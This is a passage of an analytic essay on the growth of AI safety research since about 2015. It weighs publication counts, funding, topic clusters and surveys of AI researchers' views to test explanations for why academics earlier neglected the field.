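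*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) covers 383 papers, selected from nearly 2,800 because their stated motivation was a clear need for safe AI and their lessons extended beyond one application. The search ended on 1 November 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of papers had grown since 2016, and they assume that the spread of deep learning partly caused this. The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers in data, and the smallest was about undesirable behaviour, the category that contains the arguments about superintelligence.

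Riedel and Deibel applied the strictest test in their database of work on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. They left out any paper that its authors would probably have written even if nobody had worried about such systems. This test should exclude relabelled work, but applying it meant guessing at people's motives. They found 92 technical papers for 2019 and 82 for 2020, a fall they could not explain, while blog posts rose from 125 to 161. Their coverage is comprehensive only from 2016, and only for organisations with a declared interest in safety, so it cannot show whether output changed in 2015.

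The best recent data come from conferences, where most machine-learning research appears. For *Whose Safety?*, a paper meant to show how little AI safety research deals with racism, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Counting only papers about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, Silva found 34 in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* applied a similar method to the three leading machine-learning conferences and found 9 papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. The two counts agree closely for the years they share, but both relied on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and may share mistakes. Silva also ran a second model from another developer on a sample. Where the two models disagreed,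 a human reader agreed with the DeepSeek labels 73 percent of the time.

The table compares five counts for 2020. ETO's figure is an estimate that assumes smooth growth between 2017 and 2022.

| Count | What qualifies | Papers in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | Anything commonly linked to AI safety | about 5,000 |
| Riedel and Deibel | Technical work that concern about transformative AI motivated | 82 |
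| Azmi and colleagues | Well-cited publications with the label | 38 |
| Silva | Work on highly capable systems at ten conferences | 34 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Work on advanced AI and misalignment at three conferences | 26 |

The claims that thousands of academics worked on AI safety in 2020 and that hardly any did can therefore both be true.

### Why share matters more than volume

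AI research as a whole was growing, so a topic could gain many papers without attracting a larger part of the profession. Growth in the number of safety papers is growth in the total number of AI papers multiplied by growth in safety's share of them. Silva gives the figures needed to separate the two.

| | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 10,736 | 14,513 | 20,160 |
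| Safety papers | 34 | 160 | 580 | 1,282 |
| Safety's share | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Safety papers if the share had stayed at its 2020 level | 34 | 53 | 71 | 99 |

The number of safety papers increased 38-fold between 2020 and 2025. Over the same period, the conferences grew 2.9-fold and safety's share of their papers grew 13-fold. Nearly all the growth came from this larger share, since there would have been only 99 safety papers in 2025 if safety had just kept pace with the conferences.

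AI ethics, which Silva counted separately, shows how misleading volume can be. Ethics papers rose almost fourfold, from 318 to 1,213, but their share rose only from 4.6 to 6.0 percent. Three quarters of the ethics papers in 2025 would have existed even if the subject had grown only as fast as everything else.

ETO reported growth of over 300 percent, which is similar to the growth in ethics papers, and much of it probably has the same explanation. The share may have changed even though ETO reported 2 percent in both years, because each figure is rounded and averages six years, five of which are in both periods. For example, a share that rose steadily from 1.6 to 2.4 percent would average 2 percent.

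A broad definition can also hide a change in a small part of the field. If Silva's data counted safety and ethics as one subject, that subject would have 352 papers in 2020 and 2,495 in 2025, and its share would have risen 2.4-fold. The combined figure would hide the 13-fold rise in safety's share, because there were nine ethics papers for every safety paper in 2020. ETO's definition includes so much other research that its curve could look the same whether alignment had grown tenfold or not at all.

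Narrow definitions have a different problem. Silva counts interpretability research on highly capable systems as safety, but puts similar research on narrower systems in a separate class for reliability and explanation. A researcher who studied how image classifiers work in 2020 and how language models work in 2025 would enter the count without having changed her question. Few systems in 2020 were capable enough to qualify, so part of the 13-fold rise comes from the definition. The size of that part is hard to estimate, but interpretability makes up more than a third of Silva's safety papers.

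Paper counts are also a poor guide to how many people made safety their main subject. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition of safety that includes robustness and explainability, and found 2,874 purely safety papers among 102,329 from twelve conferences. It identified 20,690 people who had written safety or ethics papers, 78 percent of whom had written only one. Some of these were students at the start of their careers, and the data lacked two of the largest conferences of 2025. Still, most people who published on these subjects did not specialize in them.

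### The record around 2015

The conference counts begin four or five years after Musk's gift, so the evidence for a change in 2015 comes from a few longer series. Juric and colleagues saw the rise begin in 2015, although the number of papers on AI ethics had been growing since 2003, and quickly since 2010. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of work on giving machines human values, also found that researchers began to publish in earnest around 2015. In the Scopus data, however, the count stayed between one and three papers a year from 2011 to 2016, then rose to 10 in 2017, 19 in 2018 and 31 in 2019.

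*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) contains the most relevant series. Toner and Acharya worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had sorted the world's scientific papers into clusters that cite one another. One cluster of 1,268 papers deals with the risks and future of AI, and its most cited works include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. This cluster grew steadily from 2010, five years before the grants, rather than jumping after 2015 as it should have if academics had been waiting for money to work on Bostrom's question. Toner and Acharya suggest the growth may reflect a general increase in interest in AI. Only about 41 percent of the cluster's papers are relevant to AI safety, and most of the technical work is in other clusters, so the series could hide a jump in a small group of researchers.

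FLI's grants began in September 2015, and because research takes time to publish, the papers they made possible should have appeared mostly from 2016 to 2018. Papers published in 2015 mostly describe work that researchers began in 2014 or earlier. Juric and colleagues and the review of value alignment both date rises to 2015, which is a little too early for the grants to have started them. The increase in the Scopus data from 2017 and the growth since 2016 that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found both fit the timing of the grants well.

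The 2015 grants were too small to pay for most of the growth in publications. FLI's grantees listed 43 papers in their first year. At that rate, the grants would have produced about 130 papers over the programme's three years, even if none of them would have been written otherwise. Toner and Acharya found more than 15,000 papers in eight clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Most of the people who wrote those papers had never received a grant for AI safety, so the 2015 grants could have influenced them only indirectly, for instance by making the subject respectable.

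### Other causes and their dates

Several other events happened at about the same time as the grants. The table includes a lag of a year or two between each event and any effect on published work.

| Possible cause | Date | When papers should respond | What happened then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning succeeds at recognising images | 2012 | from 2013–14 | The first influential papers on how neural networks fail and how they work |
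| First papers on adversarial examples | 2014–15 | 2015–17 | Robustness research grows slowly from 2015 and fast from about 2017 |
| FLI's grants | September 2015 | 2016–18 | The label "AI safety" spreads from 2017 |
| DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 2017–18 | The same |
| Companies hire safety researchers | from about 2016 | from 2017 | The same |
| European data law and DARPA's programme on explainable AI | 2016–17 | 2017–20 | Interpretability research grows fast, especially in Europe |
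| ChatGPT | November 2022 | late 2023 and 2024 | Safety's share of conference papers nearly triples between 2023 and 2024 |

The most likely starting point for the growth in robustness research is the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a system fail. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to see could make a neural network classify a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation in 2015. According to Toner and Acharya, their papers are the two most cited in the robustness clusters, which contain almost nothing from before 2014. Both appeared before FLI had paid out any money. The discovery gave researchers a new problem that they could study with an ordinary neural network and a standard set of images, as the ripeness explanation predicts.

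Robustness research could not have grown as it did without deep learning, but deep learning alone cannot explain the timing, since the research took off five years after the 2012 breakthrough. The delay is reasonable because researchers first had to discover that neural networks lacked robustness, and people had more reason to care once companies began using the networks in products.

For interpretability, governments may have mattered more than philanthropists. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and lawyers argued about whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Toner and Acharya suggest that this possible obligation may have accelerated European research. The European Union was a close second to the United States in interpretability but not in robustness, which supports their suggestion. In the United States,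 DARPA announced a research programme on explainable AI in 2016 and began to fund teams the next year. Like the philanthropic grants, this was money for a chosen topic, and it was part of the incentive to work on interpretability. Neither the European law nor DARPA's programme was a response to fears about superintelligence, so the growth after 2015 cannot all be attributed to Musk's funding releasing a suppressed interest in AI safety.

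AlphaGo's effect is harder to assess, because too much else happened in 2016 to isolate it in the annual figures. AlphaGo surprised many researchers and made advanced AI seem closer, and the label "AI safety" began to spread in the following year. In June 2016, Amodei, Steinhardt and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned philosophical worries into technical problems that a machine-learning researcher could start on. Azmi and colleagues searched for a phrase in the paper's title, so some of the increase they found may show only that the paper gave people a name for the subject. The paper also suggests that a question can become workable because someone states it better, not only because the technology improves. If so, the ripeness explanation does not fully excuse earlier academics, since some of them could have stated the question better themselves.

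Companies published a good deal of safety research, but universities published more. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) from selected companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The universities produced 438 papers on safety and reliability, and the companies produced 255. The companies devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to the subject, 20 percent compared with the universities' 14 percent. Companies account for a much smaller share of the articles in the broadest data, ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics for 2019 to 2024. The ten most active companies together published at most 1,787 of its roughly 56,000 articles.

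Company hiring could also have drawn academics into safety research without adding many company papers. Once DeepMind, OpenAI and later Anthropic were paying high salaries to safety researchers, a doctoral student had a career reason to publish on safety even if no professor valued it. But hiring could instead have lowered the university count, because professors and students who join a company stop adding to it.

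Of the causes considered so far, ChatGPT best matches the timing of its turning point. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Groups that started projects in response would have struggled to meet most 2023 conference deadlines, so their first papers would mostly have appeared in 2024. In Silva's data, safety's share rose by one percentage point in the three years to 2023, then by 2.5 points in the next year. In the other conference count, the rise was even sharper, from 1.5 to 4.2 percent. The steepest growth therefore began about eight years after FLI's first awards.

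Even so, ChatGPT changed several things at once. People who had never thought about advanced AI could now talk to one, so inattention became less common. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model that academics could run and inspect on their own computers, which let them study more questions. Hinton and Bengio warned publicly about extinction that spring, and papers on language models became an easy way to get attention. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that articles on large language models increased by 886 percent between 2019 and 2024. Every explanation of the earlier absence except merit predicts a surge in 2024, and even someone who had judged the old work poor might have found the new work better.

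The early grants may also have made the later surge possible. When thousands of researchers turned to language models in 2023, some of the safety methods they used came from people whom Open Philanthropy and others had supported for years. Without that small field, newcomers would have had fewer problems to work on and fewer papers to build on. Publication counts cannot measure this effect, since nobody can observe a world with ChatGPT but no earlier AI safety field.

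### Which topics grew

If money had been the main cause, the topics closest to funders' concerns should have grown fastest. Toner and Acharya's clusters allow a comparison.

| Topic | Papers | Dates of the most cited works | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | 2014, 2015 | Almost none before 2014, rapid from about 2017 |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | 2014 | Rapid in the second half of the 2010s |
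| Reward learning | 4,039 | 2000, 2004, 2009 | Steady in the early 2010s, then faster, but less explosive than the other two |
| AI risks and futures | 1,268 | 1988, 2005, 2014, 2016 | Steady since 2010 |

Reward learning is the technical topic in the table most closely connected to alignment. Researchers build systems that infer what people want from their behaviour or feedback, instead of following a goal written by a programmer. Russell helped invent one of its main techniques in 2000, and Open Philanthropy funded his centre at Berkeley partly to develop this approach. Yet it grew more slowly than robustness, which interested the early safety funders less. Toner and Acharya also found that researchers did much of this work for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to their users.

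How well each topic fit existing methods explains the difference better. A researcher who wants to publish on adversarial examples can attack a well-known network, report how often the attack succeeds and compare the result with last year's best. Machine-learning researchers already worked this way. Toner and Acharya wonder whether the prestige of adversarial examples led people to neglect related problems. In reward learning, by contrast, many researchers needed robots and human volunteers, and there was no agreed way to score whether a machine had learned what a person wanted.

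This pattern supports a modest version of the incentives explanation. Academics chose the safety problems that led most easily to publications, and those problems did not need dedicated funding. The pattern also fits the merit explanation, since a researcher may sincerely think that a problem with a clear measure of success is better science. ETO's citation figures are harder to square with the incentives explanation. Between 2017 and 2022 the average article on AI safety received 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI research as a whole, so academics who cared only about citations would have had good reason to work on AI safety as ETO defines it. However, a few famous papers can raise an average a great deal (the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues had more than 6,000 citations by 2022), and someone who wrote about superintelligence could not have expected to be cited as often.

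The later growth of reward learning fits the ripeness explanation. Toner and Acharya's data end in about 2020. Within two years, OpenAI was using a form of reward learning to make language models follow instructions, and it used the same approach for ChatGPT. By 2025, training models to behave as intended was the third-largest topic in Silva's data, with 398 papers. Interpretability had 761, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, had 422. Researchers had known the basic idea of reward learning for two decades, but many more worked on it once a popular product depended on it.

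The topics that most concern people worried about extinction are still rare at the conferences. Silva found 28 papers in six years (1.3 percent of the safety papers) on four of these topics combined: AI systems that deceive their developers, ways to contain a system that may be hostile, tests for dangerous abilities, and biological weapons. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found more papers on some of these topics, including 55 on tests for dangerous abilities, but only 9 on containment. Many researchers in these areas publish on the web or in company reports, so the conference counts understate the amount of work. Still, if the growth since 2015 had come mainly from academics who secretly shared Bostrom's fears, one would expect more of them to write about the things he feared.

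Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh noticed that some researchers had changed how they explained their work. Earlier papers on training agents safely presented the problem mainly as a technical difficulty in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. More recent papers on similar problems explicitly mention aligning machines with human goals. Some of this may be relabelling, but some researchers may have noticed a connection to alignment that they had missed.

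### Growth without dedicated money

Conference papers usually list the authors' employers and thank their funders, so readers can check how much of the growth came from dedicated money. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* checked about 2,300 safety papers from 2019 to 2026. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 of them, the Long-Term Future Fund (a smaller charity) in 10, and FLI in 8. About 600 papers had some connection to an organisation or funder with a special interest in safety, including companies such as Google DeepMind.

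In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection of this kind. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text had one, or 16 percent. Papers without any such connection rose from 4 to 804, accounting for about 85 percent of the growth. The true share is probably a little lower, because the search may have missed about a tenth of the affiliations, and someone who attended a workshop that Open Philanthropy paid for might not mention it years later. But even if the search missed half of the 2026 connections, most of the growth would have come from people with no visible link to dedicated money.

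This is hard to explain if academics had been waiting only for grants. It is much easier to explain if they started working on safety because they had language models to study, or because safety had become a good subject for a career. The second possibility still involves incentives, but they would be status and jobs, which appeared gradually, rather than the money that appeared in 2015.

A comparison between countries gives a similar result. Most of the philanthropic money for AI safety went to the United States and Britain, and very little went to China or India. According to ETO, articles with American authors increased by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024, those with British authors by 119 percent, those with Chinese authors by 365 percent, and those with Indian authors by 1,481 percent. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because Chinese and Indian research was growing quickly in many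 subjects. ETO's growth figures for research on autonomy, which includes self-driving cars and teams of cooperating machines, provide a rough correction.

| | Growth in AI safety, 2019–2024 | Growth in autonomy, 2019–2024 | Safety's growth relative to autonomy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 28% | 1.66 ÷ 1.28 = 1.30 |
| China | 365% | 268% | 4.65 ÷ 3.68 = 1.26 |

Safety research grew by nearly the same amount relative to autonomy research in the two countries, although only one had large philanthropic funders. Autonomy is just one comparison topic, and ETO's broad definition of safety would hide a difference in a small subject such as alignment. Dedicated funding seems to have made little difference to growth after 2019 in the field as ETO defines it.

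In 2020, Gavin Leech argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that academics contributed a great deal to AI safety without dedicated funding. He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academics worked on technical AI, whereas a thorough 2019 review of the dedicated safety field listed only about 110 researchers. If even a tiny fraction of the academics' work was relevant to safety, it could match the specialists' entire output.

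Leech calculated the relevant fraction of academic work, R, as

R = (C × O × L) + (S × L).

C is the fraction of AI research aimed at making systems more capable, and O is the fraction of that research that also makes present systems safer. S is the fraction of AI research aimed directly at safety. L is the fraction of present-day safety work that will still help with far more advanced systems. Leech assumed that a unit of academic work was 80 percent less useful than a unit of work aimed directly at advanced AI.

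With invented values of 0.9 for C, 0.05 for O, 0.02 for S and 0.1 for L, R is 0.0065, or 585 of 90,000 academics. After the discount they are worth 117 specialists, about as many as the dedicated field had. If L is 0.01, they are worth only 12. The result depends almost entirely on how much of today's safety research will apply to much more powerful machines, which nobody knows. Leech had some reason to choose a higher value for L, because six of the 11 proposals in a recent list for aligning advanced AI relied on being able to see inside the system, which many academics were already studying.

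Several readers who worked on AI safety thought the discount was much too small. One estimated that specialists did about 70 percent of the work by value, since alignment probably needs focused attention and people with other goals will rarely solve its central problems. Another argued that more than 90 percent of research on explainability did little to show how a model really works. If so, much of the rapid growth in interpretability after 2015 was in work that alignment researchers did not want. A third reader pointed out that the same argument applies to almost any neglected problem. Few scientists work directly on ageing, for example, but much of biology is relevant to it. Leech agreed that weighting the work by its value would be better than counting researchers, and concluded that his argument was sound even though his numbers were probably wrong.

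Leech also predicted that if the trend continued, ordinary academic incentives could eventually produce more safety research than the dedicated field. By 2026 this had happened, at least by number of papers at the main conferences. If Leech was also right about the value of this work, academics had never neglected AI safety as badly as its advocates believed, and bad incentives explain less than they seemed to. In his critics' view, most of the growth after 2015 was in neighbouring subjects, and few academics have taken up the problem that worried Bostrom.

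## What researchers thought of the question and of the early work

The merit explanation is that academics before 2015 had rejected either the question of AI safety or the existing work on it. A panel, a set of interviews and several surveys provide evidence of what researchers thought of the question. Evidence of what they thought of the work comes mostly from Open Philanthropy, which asked experts to read MIRI's papers before deciding how much money to give MIRI.

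### The panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned a study of long-term AI futures in 2008, when he was president of the AAAI, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members of the study, including the two chairs. The members were leading researchers, not a sample of the profession. They talked by email and telephone for several months and then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

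One subgroup considered the fear that machines might improve themselves until people lost control of them. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that the members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup proposed that AI researchers explain to the public why such outcomes were unlikely.

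But the members also agreed that more research would be valuable into understanding and verifying everything a complex system might do. Some wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly and find out how likely it was. Another subgroup, focused on the near future, recommended research on systems that can explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly.

The panel rejected the scenario that worried MIRI but recommended much of the research that FLI later paid for. At least four members won FLI grants in 2015: Selman, David Parkes, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman. Veloso's grant was for robots that explain their decisions, which is almost exactly what the panel had recommended six years earlier, so she could have applied without changing her views.

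Horvitz and Selman summarised the mood of the discussions but reported no votes, so the number of members who dissented is unknown. The AAAI also had a reason to sound reassuring, because public fear rarely helps a research field and some members thought that books and films about the "singularity" were creating a sense of urgency among the public.

In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the panel saw no great urgency and found the warnings, which had come from outside AI, too alarmist. Five years later, he says, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that assumed someone would eventually supply the perception, and it was now available. Selman doesn't mention funding, and if he showed the slides in Puerto Rico, where the session on the subject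 had the same full title, Musk had not yet announced his gift. This is one man's impression, but he was well placed to form it, and it supports the ripeness explanation that opinion began to shift before the money came because AI had advanced.

### Kruel's interviews

In 2011 and 2012 the blogger Alexander Kruel emailed AI researchers to ask when human-level AI would arrive, whether it might cause human extinction, and whether people were worrying about this enough. He told them he was not a journalist, had no academic post, and was writing for LessWrong, a community blog Yudkowsky had founded. AI Impacts counts 37 interviewees in *Kruel AI Interviews*. Of the 27 it classified, 10 worked on artificial general intelligence, as few AI researchers did at the time, and 13 worked on other kinds of AI. Most of the 37 seem to have found extinction implausible.

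Kruel asked interviewees both whether it was important to work out how to make AI safe before building it and whether this work needed less money, no more, a little more, much more or vastly more. Seven interviewees' answers show the range of views.

| Interviewee | Extinction from badly made AI | Importance of the research, or money needed | Awareness of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson | 0.01% this century | A little more money now, vastly more later | Too low |
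| David Plaisted | Less likely than a nuclear or biological disaster | Important | Probably too low |
| Hector Levesque | Low | As important as watching for risks in any technology | Low, because the technology is so far behind |
| Brandon Rohrer | Under 1% | No more money | High |
| Tim Finin | 0.1% | Not important | About right |
| Peter Bentley | Extremely unlikely | People are the danger, not computers | Public fears exaggerated |
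| Pat Hayes | Zero | Not important | Public fears exaggerated |

Hayes and Bentley plainly rejected the question on its merits. Hayes called the idea of extinction ludicrous. Plaisted and Levesque were closer to the ripeness explanation. Plaisted had long wondered about such questions and was surprised that people were not more concerned, but he was not worried yet because the problems of AI seemed so difficult. Levesque thought concern was low because AI had fallen so far short of earlier predictions.

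Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, was the most favourable. He told Kruel that the goals of LessWrong were extremely important. As an emeritus professor at Stanford, he could say what he liked without worrying about tenure. But he wanted only a little more money for the problem at that point, and larger sums as human-level AI came closer.

None of these seven mentioned grants or careers, but this is weak evidence against the incentives explanation, because Kruel did not ask his interviewees why they worked on other subjects or whether they would switch if someone paid them.

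Some people declined to answer but gave their reasons. One said he was a roboticist and not a futurist. Another thought speculation about AI was a waste of time until someone like Newton or Einstein had a new idea. A third said that he should know more about the subject but didn't, and that he was unwilling to give a firm opinion in public, though he might say more in a bar. His answer shows both inattention and some concern for reputation. Kruel also reported that one professor had told him the subject was important and that he would now do research on it. If he did, an email was enough to recruit him, and a lack of money had not been keeping him away.

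### Earlier polls and the Müller–Bostrom survey

AI researchers had considered the possibility of losing control of AI long before Kruel wrote to them. In 1972 Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI in Britain, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie published only a sentence about the result and did not say how many people had answered, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody had considered the question. Almost no research followed, perhaps because researchers could have done so little about the risk in 1972.

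At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, the organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 said in more than fifty years and 50 said never. Someone with either view had a good reason to leave work on the dangers of such machines to others.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report both polls and the best-known survey from just before the 2015 funding. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to four groups and asked them to suppose that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives the average probabilities for the two bad outcomes.

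| Group | Invited | Replied | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 17% | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 12% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | about 250 | 26 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 13% | 8% |

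Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts saw about a one in three chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. That figure depends heavily on who answered. About two thirds of the replies came from two groups of people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised, and these groups were much more pessimistic than the others. Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts in AI. Those 29 put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 21 percent.

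People who thought the subject silly may also have ignored the invitation. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and famous critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. To check whether non-respondents held different views, they pressed 28 of them for answers and received three. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to rule it out.

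Before *Superintelligence* and Musk's gift, 29 of the most cited researchers in AI put the chance of existential catastrophe at 8 percent on average, which is surprisingly high. This suggests that at least some of them did not dismiss the danger. But a few very worried people can raise an average a good deal, and Müller and Bostrom did not ask whether anyone should work on the problem. A professor could have answered 8 percent and also thought that research on it would be useless for another thirty years.

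### The first broad survey, in 2016

By 2015, people worried about AI risk could point to eminent researchers who shared their concern. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, recommended the blogger Scott Alexander's list of prominent researchers and their views on the risks. Alexander chose the researchers for their prestige, so readers could not tell from the list how common those views were. AI Impacts later explained that it had been hard to tell whether the people who spoke publicly were a loud minority or the visible part of a larger group.

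Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers for AI Impacts and published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The invitation did not mention the topic and respondents were paid, so the sample probably included more people uninterested in it than Müller and Bostrom's did. Four fifths of respondents worked in universities. Respondents had fewer citations than those who ignored the invitation and were somewhat less experienced, with an average of 8.6 years since starting a doctorate compared with 11.1.

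Grace and colleagues showed some of the respondents an excerpt from an argument by Russell. He says the danger of highly advanced AI comes from machines being very good at achieving goals that people have specified badly, not from their becoming conscious or malevolent. These respondents then answered three questions about this problem.

Five percent of respondents said the problem was among the most important in the field, 34 percent said it was important, and 31 percent said it was moderately important. Another 19 percent thought it was unimportant, and 11 percent thought it was not a real problem.

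Sixty-three percent of respondents said working on the problem now was less valuable or much less valuable than working on other problems in the field, 28 percent said it was equally valuable, and only about 8 percent said it was more valuable. They were more evenly divided on its difficulty. A third thought it harder than other problems in the field, and a quarter thought it easier.

Many researchers therefore agreed with Russell that the problem was real but thought their colleagues should work on something else first. This is what the ripeness explanation predicts, although the respondents did not give their reasons. Some may have thought the problem too distant, others that nobody knew how to start, and others that ordinary progress in AI would solve it. Respondents broadly supported the premises of AI safety arguments, but few agreed that the work was urgent, which is what people who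 make these arguments usually conclude. AI Impacts nevertheless summarised the results as broad support for both the premises and the conclusions.

The researchers were more supportive when asked about society as a whole. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, which they defined as research on minimising the risks of AI instead of improving its capabilities. Of those who answered, 47 percent said more than at present, 41 percent said about the same and 11 percent said less. Respondents could say that society should do more without committing to do anything themselves. The definition also covered far more than Russell's problem, so a researcher who wanted safer self-driving cars could agree without considering superintelligence.

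This survey comes closest to measuring opinion before the funding, since only 37 teams had FLI grants in 2016 and very few respondents could have had a financial interest in their answers. But it came after Bostrom's book and the open letter, and only two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Respondents had also just read Russell's argument, which could convince someone who had never thought about the problem, so their agreement shows how they reacted to the argument rather than what they believed beforehand.

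Suppressed interest is also hard to detect from an average response. If 8 percent of the 1,634 people whom Grace and colleagues contacted thought Russell's problem more valuable than the rest of the field, there were about 130 such researchers at two conferences. Far fewer worked on it full time in 2014. A small minority with suppressed interest could have supplied most of the early entrants to AI safety, even if nearly everyone else had stayed away on the merits.

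### What changed in later rounds

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 and kept several questions. The comparisons below come from its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 round.

| Answer | 2016 | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is important or among the most important in the field | 39% | 54% (2023) |
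| It is harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% (2023) |
| Society should prioritise safety research more | 49% | 69% (2022) |
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is at least about as likely to be right as wrong | 50% | 54% (2022) |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% (2022) |

For the 2016 question on priorities, Grace and colleagues give 47 or 48 percent, while AI Impacts uses 49 percent when it compares the rounds. The second-highest answer option about Russell's problem was published as "an important problem" in 2016 and "a very important problem" in 2023. If respondents saw the same change of wording, the true increase was probably larger than the table suggests.

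Researchers became more likely to call Russell's problem important and difficult, and more of them wanted society to act on it. Their opinion of the most dramatic scenario hardly changed, and in 2023 respondents still did not generally consider Russell's problem more valuable to work on than other problems. This fits the publication record, in which research on reliability and interpretability grew much faster than research on containing hostile machines.

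The proportion of researchers who said society should do more safety research than it was already doing rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022, even though the field grew several times over in that period. If researchers had wanted a fixed amount of safety research, this growth should have reduced the proportion asking for more, so the rise in support is more impressive than it looks.

Most of the rise may have come before ChatGPT drew wide public attention to AI. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, found that 68 percent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. The figure in 2016 was 47 percent, but according to the paper, different definitions of safety may explain some of the gap. With that caveat, opinion seems to have shifted in the late 2010s, after funders had begun to pay for safety research and while neural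 networks were improving quickly. The figures don't show how much each of these contributed to the shift.

The surveys also can't show that anyone changed their mind. In 2016 the median respondent had been in the field for only six years, and the profession then grew so fast that many of those who answered in 2022 can't have been researchers in 2015. Opinion may have shifted mainly because young people who had always found Russell's argument sensible came to outnumber older colleagues who had not.

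### The survey from University College London

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to how AI Impacts questioned researchers. They argue that its survey treats researchers as experts who can foresee the future and asks them to put probabilities on events such as human extinction. In their view, this hides how uncertain and divided researchers are and leaves no room for worries the survey's designers did not think of. They also note that the organisation behind the survey has a particular interest in existential risk.

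Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers also suspected AI Impacts' funding had influenced its questions, since some of the money came from backers who had supported campaigns on existential risk. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers were concerned about such a risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. The 2016 survey had support from FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy, which all had an obvious interest in the answer. But 63 percent of respondents called Russell's problem less valuable to work on than other problems, which would probably have disappointed anyone who wanted an alarming result.

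O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They collected the names of 165,226 authors of recent AI papers from the preprint server arXiv and wrote to 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran in June and July 2024, well before its publication, and 4,260 responses were complete enough to use. The response rate was 7.6 percent. Over three quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

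The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most AI researchers regard AI as a normal technology and worry about what people will do with it. They present the result as a corrective to the emphasis on speculative, long-term dangers.

The apparent size of the worried minority depends partly on how one sorts the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control (4.0 percent) separately from existential risk, and had further categories for advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety and people losing their power to act. Together these come to at most 12 percent, slightly more than malicious use alone, but the several categories of misuse together come to nearly 25 percent. Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand, acknowledges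 in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgment. She adds that concern about existential risk was equally common in universities and companies.

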